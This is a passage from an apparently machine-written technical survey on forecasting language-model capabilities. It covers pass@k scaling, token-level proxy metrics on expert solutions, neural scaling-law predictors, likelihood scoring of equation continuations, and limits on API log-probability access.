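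They calculated, with 97.5% confidence, how many such attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing exceeded 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, a formula gives 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10.

These limits hold only if the agent's success rate at each milestone is no higher in real use than in the trials, whatever happened earlier. A shared cause of success can break this condition. Suppose a hidden circumstance makes every attempt succeed in 1% of deployments, and every attempt fails in the rest. Each of two milestones then has a 1% success rate in separate trials, but the agent completes both in 1% of deployments, not the 0.01% found by multiplying the two rates. The limits also apply only to the current agent, so a better model would need new trials.

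### Predicting success over many attempts

The chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts is called pass@k. If the model solves the problem with probability p each time, independently of earlier attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

When the success rate p is very small, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is nearly k·p, so 100 attempts raise the log-odds by about 4.6. On a graph of log-odds, 100 attempts by one model look the same as one attempt by a model with a hundred times the success rate. A forecaster who mixes results from one attempt with results from 100 can mistake extra attempts for greater capability. The extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the correct answer among the failures.

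METR notes that evaluators usually compare agents at a fixed budget. This works well if scores level off early, but is less informative if they keep rising with spending. In that case, a forecaster can fit a separate trend for each budget instead of picking a single score for each model.

On each problem, the chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially as k increases. But *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that over many problems, the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of k, because a small fraction of problems have extremely low success rates. If a test contains equal numbers of problems with success rates of 1 in 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the average pass@k is 15% for 10 attempts, 35% for 100, 55% for 1,000 and 75% for 10,000 (own arithmetic). With each tenfold increase in attempts, the model solves most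 of the next group of problems.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this curve from few samples. The usual method is to plot either log(−ln(pass@k)) or log(pass@k) against log(k) and fit a straight line. But all the points come from the same samples, so their errors are not independent, and some points are noisier than others. The power law may also hold only for values of k larger than those in the sample. In the paper's tests, the fitted lines sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

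Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how the success rates are distributed across problems. They assume a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that makes the observed numbers of successes and failures most likely. Their forecast is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over this distribution. They also take more samples from hard problems by always sampling next from a problem with the fewest successes so far.

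The method was checked against 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. Its predictions were closer to the actual results than those of earlier methods across the models and tests tried. Sampling hard problems more often helped on simulated data, but its separate benefit could not be isolated on these tests.

The forecast still depends on the part of the distribution closest to zero, where there is the least data. With a beta distribution, the share of unsolved problems eventually falls as a power of k and approaches zero. If a tenth of the problems are impossible for the model, that share cannot fall below 10%. But 100 failures in 100 attempts are almost as likely on a problem with a success rate of 1 in 100,000 as on an impossible one. Kazdan and colleagues could not measure rates below about 1 in 10,000. They also assume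 that attempts are independent, which excludes agents that learn from earlier failures.

Better estimates of low success rates can still help forecast the capabilities of future models. An evaluator could use the method to estimate the single-attempt success rate of each model in a series, then extend the trend. Kazdan and colleagues did not test this. They showed only that a model's success in a few attempts can predict the same model's success in many.

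### Training a model to reveal an ability early

Another way to get a measurable success rate is to fine-tune weak models, which means training them further on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that this makes an ability appear in less capable models. They fine-tuned models on different amounts of task data and fitted a curve to how the point at which the ability appears shifts with the amount of data. Extending the curve back towards no fine-tuning forecasts when ordinary models will show the ability. This resembles van Adrichem and colleagues' method of giving weak models hints and then setting the strength of the hint to zero.

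Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. In some cases, they could predict from small models whether a model with up to four times as much compute would score above chance. This is a forecast for a future model, but over a short range. The forecast also assumes that fine-tuning leads to the same ability as larger-scale pretraining. If fine-tuning teaches a shortcut that works only on the benchmark, the forecast will place the ability at too small a scale.

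*Before They Can Solve* (2026) deals with the related problem of predicting how well a base model will work as a coding agent after further training. It takes a record of an agent's work, stops just before a decisive step, and measures the probability the base model gives to the correct action. The score is in bits per byte, the measure that Bhagia and colleagues used for correct answers. For example, if a model gives a 40-byte action a probability of 1 in 1,024, the score is 10 bits divided by 40 bytes, or 0.25 (own arithmetic). Lower scores are better, and even a model that never completes the task gets a score. However, like any score based on a single reference solution, it can underestimate a model that would have solved the problem another way.

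## Scoring expert-written solutions token by token

*Before They Can Solve* scores a single decisive action. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) instead scores an expert's written solution and records more about each token than its probability. Unlike expert best-of-N, this method doesn't need a person to help the model at every step.

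### What the method records

At each point in the solution, Patel and colleagues compare the model's next-token probabilities with the token the expert wrote, here called y. They calculate ten measures, four of which are versions of top-k accuracy.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln p(y) |
| Top-k accuracy, for k = 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 1 if y is among the model's k most probable tokens, otherwise 0 |
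| Entropy | −Σ p(v)·ln p(v) over all tokens v, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size |
| Rank | The position of y when the tokens are in order of probability |
| Reciprocal rank | 1/rank |
| Margin | The highest probability of any token, minus p(y) |
| Wrong confidence | The highest probability of any token if that token is not y, otherwise 0 |

Entropy is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on the expert's token. It is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one token and high when many tokens are about equally likely.

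The score for a solution is a weighted average of one measure over its tokens:

score = Σ wₜ·mₜ / Σ wₜ.

Here mₜ is the measure at token t and wₜ is the token's weight. The weights are set in eight ways: equal weights, p(y), 1 − p(y), entropy, 1 − entropy, the token's frequency in the expert solutions, 1 − frequency, and a weight that favours tokens whose loss is near the average for the solution. Patel and colleagues reverse the sign where a lower value is better, then average over all the problems in a test. Ten measures and eight weightings give 80 scores for each model.

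*Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be* (Patel, 2026) uses only the last 1,000 tokens of each expert solution, because this worked better than using all of it. It keeps solutions that end in a wrong answer, since real experts make mistakes. The "experts" in its experiments were other language models. Patel argues that a handful of expert solutions will always be easier to get than the full environment needed to run a test.

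### Why weights can matter

Suppose a shop raises a price of £80 by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. An expert writes: "The price rises to 100. The cut is 25% of 100, so the price ends at 75." If every word, number and symbol is one token, this solution has 21 tokens. The final answer depends on the second "100", because a model that writes "80" there will subtract 20 and end at £80. The table compares two invented models (own arithmetic).

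| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the decisive token | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Probability of each of the other 20 tokens | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average loss | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Loss weighted by 1 − p(y) | 0.79 | 0.23 |

Model A has the lower average loss, even though it would get the decisive token wrong 90% of the time, because its small advantage on 20 easy tokens outweighs its higher loss on the decisive one. Weighting by 1 − p(y) ranks the models correctly.

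Weighting by entropy would not help here. If Model A gives all the remaining probability at each token to one alternative, every token has the same entropy, including the one it gets wrong, and the weighted loss stays at 0.21. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a related criticism of training methods that use entropy to find the important tokens. Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is, not how close the model came to choosing another token.

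In experiments on reasoning models, Patel and colleagues' selection procedure chose top-1 accuracy weighted by 1 − frequency more often than any other single score. They explain that nearly every model predicts punctuation and common words well, so rare tokens such as variable names and technical terms separate the models better. This explanation is doubtful if "frequency" means a token's share of the text, as their definition suggests. A token that makes up 5% of the text would still have a weight of 0.95, so the score would be almost a plain average. Unweighted top-1 accuracy was the second most common choice. Much of the improvement may therefore come from replacing loss with top-1 accuracy, which limits how much a single very improbable token can affect the score.

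### Ranking models that already exist

The first experiment ranked 18 finished reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard tests of mathematics, science, professional knowledge and programming. In each round, Patel and colleagues held back two tests. They used the results of 60% of the models on the other four to choose or combine the scores, then ranked all 18 models on the two held-back tests. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted rankings and the models' actual accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the order is perfect, and 0 means there is no relationship.

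| Basis of the ranking | Mean correlation | Range over the six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 | 0.25 to 0.54 |
| rBridge | 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.55 |
| One score | 0.54 | 0.42 to 0.64 |
| Three scores combined | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.86 |
| All 80 scores, linear ranker | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.88 |

rBridge is an earlier method that weights the loss on each expert token by the probability the expert model itself gave to it. It did no better than loss on web text. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the plain average loss on the expert solutions had a correlation of only −0.27 with accuracy, compared with −0.52 for loss on web text. (The correlations are negative because a lower loss is better.) Using expert text is therefore not enough by itself. The improvement depends on what the researchers measure at each token and how they combine the measurements.

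The difference between 0.81 and 0.36 exaggerates the rankers' advantage, because they are trained on results from four other tests and the loss measure doesn't use those results. Ranking the models by their average accuracy on the four tests might work nearly as well, since models that do well on one hard test often do well on others. Patel and colleagues compare their rankers only with the two loss measures. When they trained the rankers on results from just one test, the correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models they used.

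### Predicting larger models and later stages of training

The second experiment is closer to a forecast. DataDecide is a collection of models of several sizes, trained on 25 datasets. Patel and colleagues used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to predict which datasets would produce the best 1-billion-parameter models. Their best score ordered more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train one of the larger models. Ranking the datasets by the small models' benchmark accuracy required about 10,000 times as much compute to do equally well.

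The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so 85% accuracy leaves 45 pairs in the wrong order (own arithmetic). The best score was top-5 accuracy weighted towards common tokens, though the opposite weighting worked best for reasoning models. Patel and colleagues chose this score from the 80 scores after seeing the results, so a forecaster who had to choose in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

The third experiment followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through its training. Patel and colleagues fitted the formula

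score = a − b·t^(−c)

to its early checkpoints (saved versions of the model), where t is the number of training steps. They fitted the formula to the first 350,000 steps and predicted the score at 1.3 million. The average error was 3% of the range the score covered during training. In a second series of checkpoints, from the training that turned the model into a reasoning model, they extrapolated from 22,000 steps to 40,000. The average error was 3.8%, but it was 11% on the AIME, which has only 30 problems.

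They also predicted the model's final accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests from its first 80,000 training steps, about an eighteenth of the full run. The average error was 2.4 percentage points when they fitted accuracy to the expert-solution score, 5.9 when they used loss on web text, and 5.5 when they used the number of steps. The expert-solution score gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA, its forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from the number of steps was almost exactly right.

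This comparison appears to use the expert-solution score and the loss measured on the finished model. If so, it tests only the conversion of score or loss into accuracy, and a real forecast would need to predict the score or the loss first. The forecast from training steps did not need measurements from the finished model, because the number of steps can be known in advance.

### Learning from all the token losses

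*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a neural network to predict a language model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and the probabilities of 256,000 tokens of ordinary web text rather than expert solutions. The researchers trained the network on 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. They then gave it the first 20% of a new run and had it predict accuracy for the other 80%.

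The network's average error was a little over half that of logistic curves, even though the researchers gave the curves the true future loss. The new runs also included models with up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different architecture. On these, the logistic curves' errors were about four times as large as on runs that differed from the training data only in their random seed. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher accuracy 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves.

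A version of the network that used only past accuracy achieved about 90% of the reduction in error. Token probabilities supplied the rest, about 0.16 points (own arithmetic). Giving the network the average of the token probabilities instead of the full set was no better than leaving them out. This supports the view that averaging discards useful information, but that information adds little when a forecaster already has earlier accuracy results. It might help more on a test where the early results are all at chance, which is where forecasters most need help.

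### Predicting the rest of an equation

In the methods so far, the model under test supplies the probabilities. Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, takes them from a second model, called the scorer. The benchmark consists of 1,363 equations from 138 recent physics and mathematics papers. The model under test receives the preceding 10,000 characters of the paper and the first part of an equation, and writes what it expects to come next. The scorer then measures how much this forecast raises the probability of the text that really came next:

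lift = (1/T)·[ln p(Y | X, Z) − ln p(Y | X)].

Y is the hidden text, T is its length in tokens, X is the context the scorer sees, and Z is the forecast. For the main results, Ranard replaces the second term with the result the scorer gets when it sees a similar amount of the paper's preceding text instead of a forecast. A forecast therefore has to help the scorer more than extra context does.

Ranard also counts any log-probability below −2 as −2. When a forecast matches the true text for several tokens, the scorer assigns very high probability to the forecast's next token, so the first true token that differs gets a very low log-probability. Without the limit, forecasts from GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, made the hidden text less probable than extra context did.

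With Qwen3-8B as the scorer and each model at its highest tested reasoning setting, the lift was 0.201 nats per token for GPT-5.5, 0.184 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.108 for GPT-5.4 nano. The models ranked in the same order with a much larger scorer, Kimi K2.6. As a harder test, Ranard trained the scorer to make better use of the paper's own text and gave it no forecast. GPT-5.5's forecasts still beat this baseline, but GPT-5.4 nano's did not, so the small model's forecasts may have helped mainly by showing the scorer what kind of text to expect.

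The results are meaningful only as averages. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher average lift at its high reasoning setting than at medium, but with the Qwen scorer, the high setting gave the better forecast for only 39% of the equations. In a separate test on longer passages of prose and equations, the lift was largest near the start and shrank as Ranard scored more of the passage, because a longer text has more possible continuations.

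The experiments in this section answer different questions, and only one of them predicts models from other, smaller models.

| Experiment | What it predicts | Status of the predicted model |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, reasoning models | Order of models on new tests | Already trained |
| Patel and colleagues, datasets | Order of larger models | Untrained as far as the method is concerned |
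| Patel and colleagues, OLMo-3-7B | Later scores and accuracy | Partly trained |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | Later accuracy | 20% trained |
| Ranard | Nothing: it compares models | Already trained |

None of them predicts the accuracy of a larger model before its training starts. The dataset experiment predicts only which model will be better, and its larger models already existed when the researchers ran the test.

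### Correct solutions that differ from the expert's

Ranard gives a minimal example of how scoring a reference text penalises an equivalent answer. The hidden text is "X + A + B", and the forecast is either identical or the equivalent "X + B + A". The scorer gives the hidden text an average log-probability of −0.008 per token after the identical forecast and −0.713 after the reordered one. With the limit of −2, the reordered forecast's score improves to −0.407. This is still far better than the −1.543 for no forecast with the same limit, because the scorer predicts the hidden text well again as soon as it has passed the difference.

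A model has no such chance to recover when the solution uses a different method throughout. Patel and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging over several experts, and top-5 accuracy gives full credit whenever the expert's token is among the model's five most probable tokens. A penalty that is the same for every model also doesn't affect their ranking.

But the penalty may well differ between models. By my count, nine of the 18 reasoning models come from the Qwen3 family or are built on it, and one of the three experts was Qwen3-Next-80B. A model may assign higher probability to a close relative's wording regardless of how well it reasons. Solutions from people, or from models unrelated to any of the candidates, would be a better test. The penalty could also grow as models improve and so hide their progress, as with a single wording of a step.

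### Changes from further training

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's results while leaving most of its token probabilities almost unchanged. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared the next-token distributions of the base model Qwen2.5-32B with those of two versions trained with reinforcement learning, using solutions to AIME problems. The difference from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of tokens for one version and more than 98% for the other.

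The few tokens that did change accounted for most of the difference in accuracy between the two models. When the base model wrote solutions and the team replaced a small share of its tokens with the trained model's choices, its accuracy rose towards the trained model's. The opposite replacement lowered the trained model's accuracy to the base model's level. Reinforcement learning mostly moved probability between tokens to which the base model already gave high probability.

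Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens has 20 decisive tokens, and training raises the probability of the right token at each of them from 0.5 to 0.9. The average loss falls by only 0.012 nats per token, which a forecaster could easily dismiss as noise, but the chance of getting all 20 right rises from one in a million to 12% (own arithmetic).

The Qwen Pilot Team found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed the next-token distribution at many more tokens across the whole response. Such a broad change could alter a model's score mainly by changing its style, with little change in ability. This would fit van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that loss on worked solutions follows model size less regularly after further training.

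Patel and colleagues' results suggest that better measures can partly overcome the problem. Their 18 models had been through six kinds of further training, and the ranker still put them in nearly the right order. During OLMo-3-7B's reasoning training, the chosen scores had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with accuracy. It is less clear whether a ranker fitted to today's training methods would work on a model trained in a new way.

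### More thinking with the same model

A score from a single pass over an expert's text does not reflect how long a model can think before it answers. Ranard's results show how much thinking time can matter. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5 with the Qwen scorer.

| Reasoning setting | Average hidden reasoning tokens | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.166 |
| Low | 466 | 0.191 |
| Medium | 1,664 | 0.197 |
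| High | 4,790 | 0.201 |

About 70% of the improvement came from the first 466 tokens (own arithmetic). Ranard notes that extra reasoning may have helped the model imitate the paper's notation as well as work out the mathematics. Extra reasoning can help far more on tasks with many steps, as Sinha and colleagues found when they let models reason while keeping a running total.

Forecasters can handle this by fixing a budget, as with repeated attempts. Patel and colleagues capped every model's output at 28,000 tokens when they measured its actual accuracy, so their ranking applies at that limit. A trend in single-pass scores alone would not reflect any progress from models learning to use longer reasoning well.

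### Access to the probabilities

Outside forecasters often can't get the log-probabilities these methods need. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. Of the 710 model endpoints that responded, only 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, and none returned more than 20 per token. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) reports that the documentation for OpenAI's and Google's interfaces and for a hosted version of Kimi gives the same maximum of 20.

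The limit of 20 prevents an exact calculation of entropy and hides the rank of very improbable tokens, but top-5 accuracy needs only five. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) points out that OpenAI and DeepSeek provide probabilities only for the sequence of tokens the model selected. This is a bigger obstacle, because scoring an expert's solution requires probabilities for text the model didn't write. Where an interface lets a model continue a supplied text, an evaluator could send the solution repeatedly, one token longer each time, but a solution of 1,000 tokens would take 1,000 requests.

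Access to log-probabilities is also getting worse. In April, *LLMbench* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models and Gemini 2.0 and later returned usable log-probabilities, while Claude did not. By September, *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) found that Google had withdrawn them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving GPT as the only one of the three families that still returned them. A forecaster who relies on commercial interfaces could therefore lack data for the newest models in a trend.

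One alternative is to ask a model to state its confidence in words. Hsiao found that, with recent GPT models, stated confidence worked better than log-probabilities for judging the quality of texts, especially where human judges disagreed. But Hsiao left out mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers, and a model's confidence in a judgment is different from its chance of solving a problem.

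Ranard's method is a more promising way around the problem, because the tested model only has to write text and an openly available scorer supplies the probabilities. The whole series of models needs the same scorer, because different scorers give different values. For example, GPT-5.5's lift at the high setting was 0.201 with Qwen3-8B but 0.170 with Kimi K2.6.
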